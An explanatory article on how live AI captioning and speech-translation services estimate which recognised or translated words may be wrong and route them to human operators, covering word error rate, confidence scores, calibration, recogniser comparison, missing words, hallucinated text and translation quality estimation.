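# Human review of low-confidence output in live AI captioning and interpreting

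## How live captions and interpreting are produced, and where a person can step in

Live captioning turns speech into text on a screen while the speaker is still talking. Live interpreting translates speech into another language, usually aloud. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people use captions in lectures, meetings, broadcasts and telephone calls, and people who share no language use interpreting in hospitals, courts and conference halls. Trained people did both jobs for decades. Software now does much of the work cheaply and at any hour, but it makes errors that its audience often cannot notice. A deaf reader cannot compare the caption with the voice, and a listener who needs an interpreter cannot check the translation against the original. Some services therefore employ an operator to check, correct or replace machine output during the event. The operator may be an editor, an interpreter or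 a communications assistant (a person who captions telephone calls).

### From speech to text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. Streaming ASR receives audio in short pieces and, after each piece, outputs its best guess at what the speaker has said so far. Later audio can change that guess. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the process for the sentence "I have two cats", adding 0.08 seconds of audio at each step.

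| Audio received so far (seconds) | Recogniser's text |
|---|---|
| 0.08–0.16 | I |
| 0.24–0.40 | I have |
| 0.48–0.56 | I have to |
| 0.64–0.72 | I have too |
| 0.80–0.88 | I have two |
| 0.96–1.12 | I have two cats. |

The last word was wrong for about a third of a second. Researchers call such changes revision or flicker, and a service must choose whether to show them to its audience. One common rule, local agreement, releases only the words on which two successive guesses agree. Another withholds the last word or few words of every guess. At the pace of this example, local agreement would have released the wrong "to" at 0.56 seconds, because two guesses in a row contained it. Withholding one word would have avoided the mistake, releasing "two" at 0.96 seconds, once "cats" followed it. The delay is small here, but it grows whenever the speaker pauses before the next word.

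Text that no longer changes may still be wrong. Huang and colleagues built a model that never changes a word after releasing it. When it worked in steps of 0.16 seconds, its error rate averaged 6.40% over 13 English and Chinese test sets, or 5.76% if it held back one token (a word or part of a word) that could still be revised. The model they adapted it from averaged 5.15% with the whole recording available. Any error such a system releases stays on the screen unless a person corrects it.

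Other systems revise text after displaying it. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that displays provisional text during an utterance. When it detects that the utterance has ended, it processes the whole utterance again and replaces the provisional text with a final version. Its designers can make it more accurate, but slower, by giving it more of the sound that follows each word. An operator who corrects a provisional word may be fixing an error that the software was about to fix, and the final pass may overwrite the correction unless the design locks edited words.

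### From text to another language

The traditional speech translator is a cascade of three programs: a recogniser, a machine translation system and a speech synthesiser. *NaturalFlow* (2026) notes that errors can pass from one to the next. If the recogniser outputs "fifteen" for "fifty", the translation system receives a well-formed but wrong sentence, and the listener hears it in the same steady voice as everything else. Cascades are still in use, for instance in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026), an entry to a research competition. The main alternative is the end-to-end system, a single model that turns speech into translated speech. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) points out that some end-to-end systems provide no text of the translation. A cascade therefore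 gives an operator text to inspect in both languages, while an end-to-end system may provide only audio.

Word order also complicates translation, since the words that open a sentence in one language may come late in another. *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (Paul, Imamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese research institute handled this in technology that companies used at the world exposition. A program cuts the recogniser's text into chunks shorter than a sentence, and the system translates each chunk as it arrives. When the sentence ends, the system translates it as a whole and replaces the chunk translations. In Japanese, the chunks averaged 7.8 words, against 12.8 for sentences. Chunk translations scored on average 3.68 points lower on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Replacement works for subtitles but not for synthetic speech, because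 listeners have already heard the earlier version.

Translated speech can also arrive late. Xue and colleagues ran a commercial system on English talks of about ten minutes and measured average delays of 5.3 seconds into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. These averages exclude anything the system spoke after the talk had ended. Delay also built up when the translation took longer to say than the original. From English into Japanese, sentences near the end of a talk finished more than 200 seconds late. An operator who joins such a session may hear the speaker well ahead of the translation the audience is hearing.

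### The human services

In the traditional professional service, communication access real-time translation (CART), a trained person captions an event live. Many CART providers are stenographers, who press several keys at once on a special keyboard to record sounds, which software expands into words. *Scribe*, an article on captioning by groups of untrained typists, puts the training at two to three years. Speakers average 141 words a minute and can reach 231, while ordinary typing runs at 60 to 80. The article reports that CART costs $120 to $200 an hour and must be booked in advance for at least an hour. Those prices are some years old. The need to book is one reason captioning software spread into classrooms and casual meetings.

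A respeaker listens to the speech and repeats it to a recogniser prepared for their voice, adding punctuation and sometimes shortening or rephrasing (Moores, 2020, *Fostering access for all through respeaking at live events*). The respeaker can then adjust the text on screen while listening to and repeating what comes next. Initial training lasts two to three months. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, recommended a delay of no more than three seconds for live subtitles, but the average was 5.6 seconds in its last round of measurements, in 2015. In the United States, respeakers are called voice writers and provide CART alongside stenographers.

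Respeaking already combines a person with a machine, and some versions include a form of review. *Live TV Subtitling through Respeaking* (Pražák, Loose et al., 2021) describes a system at Czech Television that withholds up to four of the most recent words from viewers, because those words may still change, and can highlight them for the respeaker. If one is wrong, the respeaker presses a key to erase the withheld words and says them again. The words must reach the respeaker's screen within half a second for this to work.

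Interpreters work in two main ways. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker talks, typically from a soundproof booth into the audience's earphones, lagging two to five seconds behind on average (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Machine Interpreting*). In consecutive interpreting, the speaker and interpreter take turns. The speaker's turn may last from one sentence to 15 minutes, and a good rendering takes about three quarters as long as the original.

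Interpreters also deal with their own doubts. They ask the speaker to clarify, tell listeners that an unclear word may have been "revenue", and can refuse to work when the sound is too poor. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which software equalled or beat human interpreters on particular accuracy measures, although users often still find it worse to use. Sperber and colleagues suspect that this is because the measures leave out how interpreters handle doubt. If so, more accurate speech recognition or translation would not be enough to make the software as good to use. The service would also need a way to detect when its output may be wrong and act on it.

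### Counting errors and weighing them

A recogniser can go wrong with a word in three ways. A substitution puts one word in place of another, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds a word that nobody said. Word error rate (WER) adds up the three and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "The nurse said you should not take these two tablets", and the caption reads "Nurse says you should not take these two new tablets". The caption drops "the", changes "said" to "says" and adds "new". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%. Inserted words count as errors but not as words spoken, so WER can exceed 100%.

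If the only error is a missing "the" or a missing "not", the WER is 10% either way, because one of the ten words is missing. The missing "the" harms no reader, but without "not", a patient reads an instruction to take the tablets.

Such errors occur in practice. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a patient who said "I don't see that larger circular rash" and whose transcript left out the "don't". They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated medical consultations, transcribed them, and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate (WER) by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes graded unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. A second language model graded the notes against facts that physicians had audited, so the result concerns harm to a written record, not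 what a human reader would have misunderstood. Still, it shows that a small rise in WER can accompany a large rise in risk.

WER also corresponded poorly with clinicians' ratings of harm in *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025). Two clinicians compared 298 faulty transcripts of patients' remarks with what the patients had said, and rated how much each fault would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They gave the same rating in 79% of cases before discussing their differences, which suggests that harm is hard to score, especially when it is mild.

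WER also usually leaves out punctuation and capital letters, which scorers remove before counting errors, as Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) observe in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*. Yet the deaf and hard-of-hearing people in their focus groups rated punctuation at 5.5 and capitalisation at 5.9 out of 7 for importance, not far below accuracy at 6.2. WER remains the standard measure in speech recognition research, but broadcasters often use measures that weight each error by severity, such as the NER model, which Davitti, Sandrelli and colleagues (2024) apply in *Using ASR Tools to Produce Automatic Subtitles for TV Broadcasting*.

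### The five parts of a review system

Any system for sending live output to a person has five parts. The first is a doubt signal, which indicates that the output may be wrong, such as a low score from the recogniser, a word that keeps changing or a complaint from a user. The second is a routing rule, which determines from the signal whether the output goes straight to the audience or to an operator. If the rule selects single words or segments, the mark it places on them is called a flag. The third part is the operator's action. The operator may retype a word, say it again, take over the session or leave the text alone. The fourth is the release policy, which determines whether the service holds text until the operator has checked it or shows it at once and corrects it afterwards. The fifth is a record of what the system flagged, what the operator did and what reached the audience, with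 times.

The Czech subtitling system has simple versions of the first four. Its doubt signal is recency, because the last few words are the most likely to change. Its rule treats all of those words alike, the respeaker's action is to erase and repeat, and the release policy is to hold. The system does not try to find wrong words that have settled.

The record is easy to neglect because the audience never sees it, but without it a service cannot tell whether its flags fall on real errors or whether its operators improve the text. Even a full log of corrections is not enough to count residual errors, the ones that still reach the audience after review, because it does not include errors that nobody flagged or corrected. Finding those takes a separate, careful transcript of what the speaker said.

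### Where the person sits

An operator can correct individual words while the machine continues to generate the text. This takes less training than stenography, and the text keeps coming if the operator falls behind. Kuhn and colleagues had 20 groups of three untrained volunteers correct a ten-minute German transcript as it appeared. WER fell from 9.3% to 6.2% on average. In the 1,381-word transcript, that is a drop from about 128 errors, or roughly one every five seconds, to about 86.

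Another arrangement has a person respeak or interpret the whole event in parallel with the machine, so that the service can switch to the human version when the automatic one fails. This requires an operator throughout, even when the machine does well, but the operator already knows the subject, the names and the speaker's accent when the switch comes. *Scribe* provides some evidence that continuity matters. In its first design, each typist heard separate pieces of audio, and the typists were slow to respond because they needed time to get into the flow of the speech. In the revised design, everyone heard a continuous stream and typed only part of it.

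In a takeover, the machine stops and a person carries on. This suits a session that has gone wrong throughout, such as a call on a bad line, where correcting single words would not be enough. However, the operator will not have followed the conversation, and the audience must wait or make do during the handover.

A person can also stand by until a user asks for help. One operator may then cover many sessions, and the user, who knows what is at stake, decides when a human is needed. But the user has to suspect an error, and unlike a garbled caption, a fluent but wrong one such as "you should take these two tablets" gives no sign of it. The service must also have somebody already on duty, because a user who asks for help in the middle of a call can't wait for a professional who has to be booked in advance.

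### Three grounds for sending output to a person

Wherever the operator sits in the process, the system needs a way to decide when to bring them in. In routing by confidence, the machine estimates how likely each word or segment is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends those with low scores to a person. This method could save the most labour, because operators check only the low-scoring output. It can work only as well as the estimates do, and words the machine leaves out are a particular difficulty because they have no score.

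Checking every line requires no estimate of the system's confidence. The volunteers in Germany worked this way, without flags to guide them, and three people reading every line cut the error rate by only a third. Those volunteers were beginners, and trained editors might do better. But operators who check everything must still work through the entire session and find the errors as well as fix them.

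Routing by subject or risk assigns work to people according to how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of the system's confidence score. A service might send every medical consultation to a human interpreter, or have an editor check every dose, date and negation in a caption. Such a rule can catch errors that a confidence threshold would miss because the system gave them high scores. However, it also assigns operators to many passages that were already correct, and it misses serious errors in conversations that nobody had classed as serious. A service can combine risk and confidence, for example by accepting a lower confidence score in a lecture than in a discussion of treatment.

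## How a speech recogniser estimates which words are wrong

A speech recogniser chooses each piece of text by scoring how well every item in its vocabulary fits the audio and, in many designs, the text it has already produced. Most methods of estimating confidence start from these scores, which give some indication of how uncertain each choice is.

### From token scores to a word score

The items in the vocabulary are tokens. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, used a recogniser with 5,000 of them. At each step the recogniser gives every token a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

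probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose a speaker says "fifteen" and the recogniser has already written "fif", with a probability of 0.98. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only four tokens can come next.

| Next token | Raw score | e^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| teen | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.60 |
| ty | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.36 |
| th | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
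| er | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The recogniser writes the token "teen" with a confidence of 0.60, and the word's other token has a confidence of 0.98. A service needs one figure for the whole word, so it has to combine the two. The mean is 0.79, the minimum 0.60 and the product 0.59. If the service sent every word below 0.7 to an operator, it would flag this word using the minimum or the product, but not the mean.

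The product also lowers the score of long words. Six tokens at 0.95 each have a mean and a minimum of 0.95 but a product of 0.74. That penalty has some justification, because long words can be wrong more often. In *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022), one recogniser got 1.1% of words with one or two tokens wrong, but 5.5% of words with more than six. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared the three ways of combining token scores on four collections of recordings. The mean was the worst at picking out errors, and there was no reliable difference between the minimum and the product (computed by adding logarithms).

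### Using the whole distribution

The top probability ignores how the rest is divided. Entropy takes all of it into account, and is largest when every token is equally likely:

H = −Σ p ln p

Dividing H by its largest possible value, ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. In the example, H is 0.83 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the confidence is 0.40. If the other three tokens had shared the remaining probability equally, "teen" would still have had 0.60, but the entropy-based confidence would have been only 0.19. Entropy therefore distinguishes uncertainty between two candidates from uncertainty spread across more of them. The confidence is not the probability that the token is right, so 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance.

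A difficulty with all these measures is that softmax probabilities tend to be too high. Laptev and Ginsburg call a recogniser overconfident when the median probability of its wrong outputs exceeds 0.9, and they describe this as typical of two common designs after too much training. Their remedy is another kind of entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

H = (Σ p^α − 1) ÷ (1 − α)

With α below 1, small probabilities count for more. At α = 1/3, a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.22 to the sum, so alternatives that softmax has given very little probability can still lower the confidence. Laptev and Ginsburg rescaled this measure to run from 0 to 1 and took the minimum over each word's tokens. On audiobook recordings, they found the resulting score 1.5 to 4 times as good at detecting wrong words as the product of top probabilities.

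Plain entropy has a weaker record. Oneață and colleagues found it no better than the top probability, and usually worse, until they applied temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the 0.60 in the example falls to 0.47, though "teen" remains the first choice. Developers choose the temperature using recordings for which they have correct transcripts. Oneață and colleagues recommended entropy with this adjustment, so its advantage seems to depend on first correcting the overconfidence.

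### Calibration and sorting

To measure calibration, researchers group words into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its words that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the words. Maximum calibration error (MCE) takes the largest gap:

ECE = Σ over bins of (words in bin ÷ all words) × |average confidence − share correct|

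MCE = largest value of |average confidence − share correct| in any bin

For example, a recogniser might output 1,000 words that fall into two confidence bins. The first contains 900 words with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 97% are right, a gap of 1 percentage point. The second contains 100 words with an average confidence of 0.70, of which only half are right, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by the number of words in each bin, is 2.9%. The maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap, is 20%. The ECE is low even though the scores are badly wrong for the doubtful words, which are the ones a review system has to decide about. The MCE reflects this problem, but it can be based on very few words, and both measures depend on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries.

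Neither measure shows how well the scores separate right words from wrong ones. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time and gives every word a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which words to check. The usual measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every correct word scores higher than every wrong one.

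The calibration of the scores and the order in which they rank words can change separately. If a service squared every score, the calibration would change but the order would not, so an operator who checked the lowest-scoring 5% would see the same words. Correcting the scale of the scores therefore does not help operators find more errors with the same amount of checking. It does let a service estimate how many errors it is about to release, and apply one cut-off to different speakers with more predictable results.

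The confidence scores that recognisers return separate correct words from wrong ones only moderately well. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers, including Amazon's and Google's, on 90 three-minute English recordings. AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. With the best cut-off for each transcript, an average of 41% to 55% of flagged words were wrong (precision) and 36% to 64% of wrong words were flagged (recall), depending on the recogniser. The researchers used the correct transcripts to choose those cut-offs. A live service has to choose its cut-off in advance, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

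### Training a separate module

A confidence module is a small program that learns from transcribed recordings which words tend to be wrong. Jia and Van hamme's takes five inputs for each word:

- the sum of its tokens' scores
- the worst rank that any of its tokens held among the candidates at that step
- the total score of all the words before it
- the total score of all the words after it
- the number of tokens in it

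The rank matters because many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences as it decodes, then picks the one with the best total score. The winning sentence may contain a token that was not the most probable at its own step. Softmax gives such a token a probability of at most 0.5, even when the rest of the sentence shows that it was right.

A network with one hidden layer of 64 units converts the five numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1. To train it, Jia and Van hamme ran the recogniser on LibriSpeech, a standard research collection of audiobook recordings, then aligned its output with the correct text and labelled each word right or wrong. The module has about 400 adjustable parameters and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance.

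They then compared it with softmax confidence, averaged over each word's tokens, on LibriSpeech recordings and on volunteers' recordings from another collection, Common Voice.

| Word-level result | MCE | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, softmax | 17.91% | 1.67% | 0.931 |
| LibriSpeech, trained module | 8.17% | 0.35% | 0.899 |
| Common Voice, softmax | 47.21% | 23.84% | 0.792 |
| Common Voice, module trained on LibriSpeech | 32.78% | 18.62% | 0.778 |
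| Common Voice, module retrained on Common Voice | 12.15% | 2.27% | 0.891 |

On LibriSpeech the module more than halved the worst calibration gap (MCE), but it had a lower AUC than softmax. The module therefore suits a service that needs a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance that the word is correct, while softmax might work better for one that only sends the lowest-scoring words to an operator. This trade-off did not appear on recordings of dinner-party conversation. After the researchers adapted both the recogniser and the module to that material, MCE fell from 23.59% to 7.46% and AUC stayed at about 0.83.

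The Common Voice results show how much the confidence module depends on training with similar material. The recogniser's WER there was 45.8%, and the module trained on audiobooks remained badly calibrated. Retraining it on 20,000 Common Voice utterances corrected most of the miscalibration and also made the module better at separating correct words from wrong ones. A captioning service would therefore need to collect careful transcripts of its own events. A log of operators' corrections would be unsuitable, because any error left uncorrected would be labelled as a correct word.

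The fourth input is a problem for live use because when a word first appears on the screen, the words after it are not yet available. A live system must either wait for them or do without. Jia and Van hamme tested the module with each input removed in turn. Without the later words, MCE on LibriSpeech rose from 8.17% to 11.87%, still well below the figure for softmax, and AUC barely changed. But the remaining inputs still came from the sentence that won the completed search, so the test does not show how the module would perform on provisional text.

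Other modules use the recogniser's internal states, which contain more information but tie the module to one design. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, trained one detector for errors caused by damaged sound and another for errors on clear speech with unfamiliar accents or vocabulary. The detectors found 52% of the errors from damaged sound and 58% of those on unfamiliar speech. Tsallis entropy, with its cut-off set to produce the same rate of false alarms, found 42% and 24%. Entropy did worse on unfamiliar speech perhaps because a recogniser can replace an unknown name with a common word that fits the sound well. An operator with a list of the speakers' names could fix many such errors.

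### Whisper in loud noise

A recogniser should become less certain as noise increases, and it does, but only up to a point. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested where that point lies for Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. They mixed 400 recorded sentences with wordless noise that had the frequencies and rhythm of speech, at 29 levels of loudness. Whisper's calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was about three to ten times as powerful as the speech, then worsened quickly.

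The correction first uses a classifier to flag tokens that are probably wrong despite a high confidence score, based on the token's probabilities, its position and a summary of the audio. A second network then sets a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, which lowers its confidence score. All other tokens keep their original scores.

| Noise about 3 to 63 times as powerful as the speech | Before | After |
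|---|---|---|
| Tokens that were wrong but scored above 0.7 | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| ECE | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Equal error rate | 28.8% | 27.8% |

The equal error rate measures how well the scores separate wrong tokens from right ones. It is taken at the cut-off where the share of wrong tokens that pass equals the share of right tokens that are flagged. Before the correction, both shares were 28.8%, and afterwards they were barely lower. The fall from 11.1% to 6.6% came mainly from lowering scores, many of which belonged to correct tokens, since only about 30% of the tokens the classifier picked out were overconfident errors.

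Few organisers would caption an event where the noise was three times as powerful as the speech. In milder noise, with the speech about three to ten times as powerful as the noise, 5.0% of tokens were still wrong despite scoring above 0.7, and the correction reduced this to 3.9%. Huo and colleagues removed obvious cases of invented text before the analysis, so their figures exclude one of the worst kinds of confident error.

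### Scoring words before the sentence ends

In streaming recognition, a word may change after it has received a score. *Earlybird* (Mahendrakar, 2026) describes a small streaming recogniser that often outputs a word before the speaker has finished saying it. Its confidence score is the product of the token probabilities, with no correction. For unfinished words, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 3.7% and 5.5% on four test sets, and words that scored 0.9 or more were right 91% to 96% of the time. On spoken commands, which were unlike the training material, ECE rose to 8.8%.

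These are good figures for unadjusted scores, but the test made the task easier by counting an unfinished word only if every word before it was right, which no live system can check. The recogniser also took back 1.3 words for every word spoken in clear audiobook recordings, and two to six in spontaneous or noisy speech. Many low-scoring words would therefore disappear before an operator could read them. It makes more sense to flag a word once it has stopped changing. By then, some of the following words are usually available, which a module like Jia and Van hamme's could use.

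### Comparing recognisers

A service can also run two or more recognisers and treat disagreement between them, rather than one recogniser's probabilities, as the sign of doubt. *MOVER* (2025) sets out the two steps of the standard procedure, ROVER. A program first aligns the outputs word by word, leaving an empty slot where one output has no match for a word in another. It then takes a vote at each position, counting an empty slot as a vote for no word. If two outputs read "you should not take" and a third reads "you should take", the third has an empty slot opposite "not", and the vote is two to one for keeping the word. ROVER uses the vote to choose the text, but a review system could also use it to flag any position where the vote is not unanimous.

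The method works best when the recognisers make different mistakes. *PersianVox* (2026) cites evidence that two common designs, CTC and RNN-T, make largely unrelated errors, and it accepts a transcript as reliable only where two recognisers of different design nearly agree. Rare words are harder to check this way. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested three recognisers of different families on human recordings of audiobooks. One missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words). At least one of the others had the right word for 54% of all the words it missed, so a comparison would have flagged these. But all three missed 21.6% of the very rare words. Some of those would still be flagged, since three recognisers can get a name wrong in three different ways. A comparison misses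 the error when all three write the same wrong word, and the study did not count these cases separately.

Agreement between recognisers can be a strong sign of accuracy and still leave most utterances for people to check. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted an utterance only if two versions of Whisper produced identical text and a language model detected nothing odd in it. In children's conversation, 2.6% of the accepted Dutch utterances and 2.0% of the accepted English ones contained an error, but only 40.5% of the Dutch utterances and 21.0% of the English ones were accepted. Children's speech is unusually difficult, and adult speech would probably pass more often. A live service would also have to pay for each additional recogniser and wait for the slowest. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti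 and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live recognisers and reports typical waits of 0.31 to 0.76 seconds for final text after the audio ended.

### Words that receive no score

A recogniser can assign probabilities only to the words it has written. If the speaker says "you should not take these two tablets" and the caption leaves out "not", there is no score for the missing word. The words on either side may all score high, because they match the audio and the sentence is still good English.

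Studies of confidence generally exclude deletions for this reason, which makes their results look better. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 deletions from their test of nine recognisers. The recognisers' average WER was about 11%, which implies roughly 40,000 errors in all, nearly a fifth of them deletions. Counting deletions as missed errors would lower a recall of 50% to about 41%.

Deletions are the main problem in some conditions. Mansoor and colleagues had one person dictate 16 messages in a whisper. Four of the eleven recognisers left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the other seven left out at most 3%. The same four lost 7% to 31% of words when 107 other people whispered a set passage. Background talk is more common on a stage than whispering, and when the team played recordings with several people talking in the background, WER rose to between 38.7% and 94.9%, mostly because words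 were missing. Two of the recognisers cut at least the last three words from four of the 16 whispered messages. A cut like this leaves no visible gap, so a reader would assume that the speaker had stopped.

Words may be lost before recognition starts. Many services use a voice activity detector, a program that decides which parts of the audio contain speech. Mansoor and colleagues controlled the detector for one of the four recognisers, and making it less strict reduced the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. No confidence method inside the recogniser could have caught the words lost this way, because their audio never reached it.

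When the audio reaches the recogniser, a separate detector can look for speech that produced no text. Peng and colleagues trained one to examine the recogniser's internal representation of each 0.08-second slice of sound and mark slices where words seemed to be missing. In artificially damaged recordings of business calls, it found 56% of deletions on average, ranging from 92% when stretches of the audio were missing to 24% in echoing rooms, where sounds run into one another. Aligning the transcript with one from a second recogniser can also reveal a deletion, because the missing word appears opposite a gap, as long as the second recogniser wrote it.

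### Invented text that scores high

Recognisers sometimes write fluent text that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one result of a wider failure, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript. Such text can score well partly because, in many recognisers, token probabilities depend on the preceding text as well as the sound. After "thank you for your", the word "attention" is likely whatever the microphone picks up, and each invented word makes the next one more predictable. A high softmax score then reflects how ordinary the phrase is. Losing the guidance of the audio may not be enough to cause hallucination. When Sayed and colleagues disrupted two recognisers by bypassing the last stage of sound processing, the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs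 they judged was a fluent invention.

Whisper has three built-in warning signals: the average log-probability of its tokens, the repetitiveness of the text, and the estimated chance that the audio contains no speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested them on *HALAS* (2026), a collection of speech recognisers' output from company earnings calls in which people had marked the invented text. Invented text appeared in 23.8% of Whisper's 3,611 outputs, though the count includes single added words such as "was". A detector built on the three signals had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 23.6%. One that used Whisper's internal states scored 62.1% on the test recordings. It found two thirds of the affected outputs, and 58% of its flags were right. The inventions that the paper's detectors missed were almost all single short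 words.

Speech-language models make this question more pressing. They join a speech encoder to a large language model through a connecting network (*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2026). Large language models are very good at continuing a text plausibly. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov studied two speech-language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral, in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026). Both models invented text in 1.1% of utterances from English parliamentary speeches. On telephone calls, Qwen-2-Audio did so in 20.6% of utterances and Voxtral in 15.8%. These counts came from an automatic rule that recognised only the clearest cases.

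The researchers also tried to detect inventions from attention, the weights that show how much the model draws on each part of the audio and of the text so far. During an invention, attention often stops moving forward through the audio and falls back to the beginning. Detectors trained on such patterns beat entropy for both models on parliamentary speech, but entropy did better on telephone calls. With Qwen-2-Audio, average entropy flagged 38% of the calls' utterances and caught 83% of those with invented text, although fewer than half of the flags were right. An attention detector trained on parliamentary speech flagged 76% of the utterances. Entropy may therefore be the safer choice for captioned telephone calls, at least until a service has transcribed enough calls to train a better detector. Both methods average over a whole utterance, so they can flag it only after the model has finished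 writing the text.

Invented text over silence is easier to stop. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) combined two recognisers, and in a few of 500 clips one of them wrote text where the other had correctly written nothing. Suppressing all output whenever the stronger recogniser detected silence removed enough of these cases to pass the developers' test, though they added this rule only after seeing the results. Such a rule can also delete real speech if it mistakes that speech for silence. When Mansoor and colleagues placed a voice activity detector in front of Whisper and discarded whatever the detector classed as silence, WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

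## How translation errors are detected while people are speaking

A speech recogniser's confidence score estimates whether the transcript matches what the speaker said. It does not measure the accuracy of the next step, in which software translates the transcript. A translation error can therefore give the listener the wrong meaning even when every word of the transcript is correct and the score is high.

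### Correct words, wrong translation

Suppose a nurse asks a patient, "Has there been any discharge?" and the recogniser transcribes every word correctly. Many languages use one word for fluid from a wound and another for leaving hospital. If the translation system picks the second, the patient hears a question about going home. Idioms cause similar trouble. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) gives the example of the Italian "in bocca al lupo", which literally refers to a wolf's mouth but means "good luck". Fantinuoli notes that current systems typically deliver their most probable translation without indicating any doubt.

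Sometimes the transcript lacks information needed to translate it. "I was tired" becomes "estaba cansado" in Spanish if the speaker is a man and "estaba cansada" if the speaker is a woman. Pauses can also change the meaning. "The nurse said the doctor was late" and "The nurse, said the doctor, was late" contain the same words but differ in who was late.

Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026), in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, had volunteers mark errors in translated speech, then checked the matching words in the transcript. The speech recogniser had got those words right in about half the cases, so even perfectly accurate confidence scores from the recogniser would not have flagged these errors.

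### From a sentence and its translation to a score

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. The software receives the source and the translation, and returns a score, a list of suspect passages (error spans), or both. In IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition at a conference on spoken language translation, competitors had to predict the scores that human judges gave. In one example, a judge found a German translation awkward in places and gave it 71.5 out of 100.

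Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, describe how a common design, COMETKiwi, works on text. A multilingual language model converts the source into a list of numbers, s, that represents its content, and converts the translation into a list of the same length, h. The program then joins four lists:

e = [h; s; |h − s|; h ⊙ s]

The third part of the joined list holds the differences between matching numbers, and the fourth part holds their products. If s were (0.8, 0.1) and h were (0.7, 0.6), the differences would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the products would be 0.56 and 0.06. The large second difference might indicate that the translation contains something the source lacks, although real lists have hundreds of entries and no single entry has such a clear meaning. A small network, trained on translations that people have already rated, turns the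 joined list into a score.

A related model, xCOMET, also marks the passages it classifies as wrong and labels each one minor, major or critical, so an operator doesn't have to search the whole sentence. A score of 0.6 from either model does not mean a 60% chance that the translation is right.

Researchers usually test these scores with Kendall's tau, which is the share of translation pairs that the model and the human judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 30% means they agree on 65 pairs in 100. The IWSLT version compares different systems' translations of the same sentence, but a live service usually has one translation of each sentence and has to choose which sentences to send to an operator. A good tau is therefore only indirect evidence that a model would flag the right ones.

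### Judging from a transcript or from the audio

The simplest way to detect translation errors in speech is a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes the audio and a text model compares the transcript with the translation. A direct model takes the audio and the translation as input, without a transcript. *SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024) gives an example of how a cascade can fail. A Spanish speaker said "campeonato" (championship), but the translation had "camp". The recogniser wrote "campamento", which does mean camp. Because the wrong transcript agreed with the wrong translation, the cascade scored the translation 0.93. A direct model scored it 0.50 and marked "camp" as a major error.

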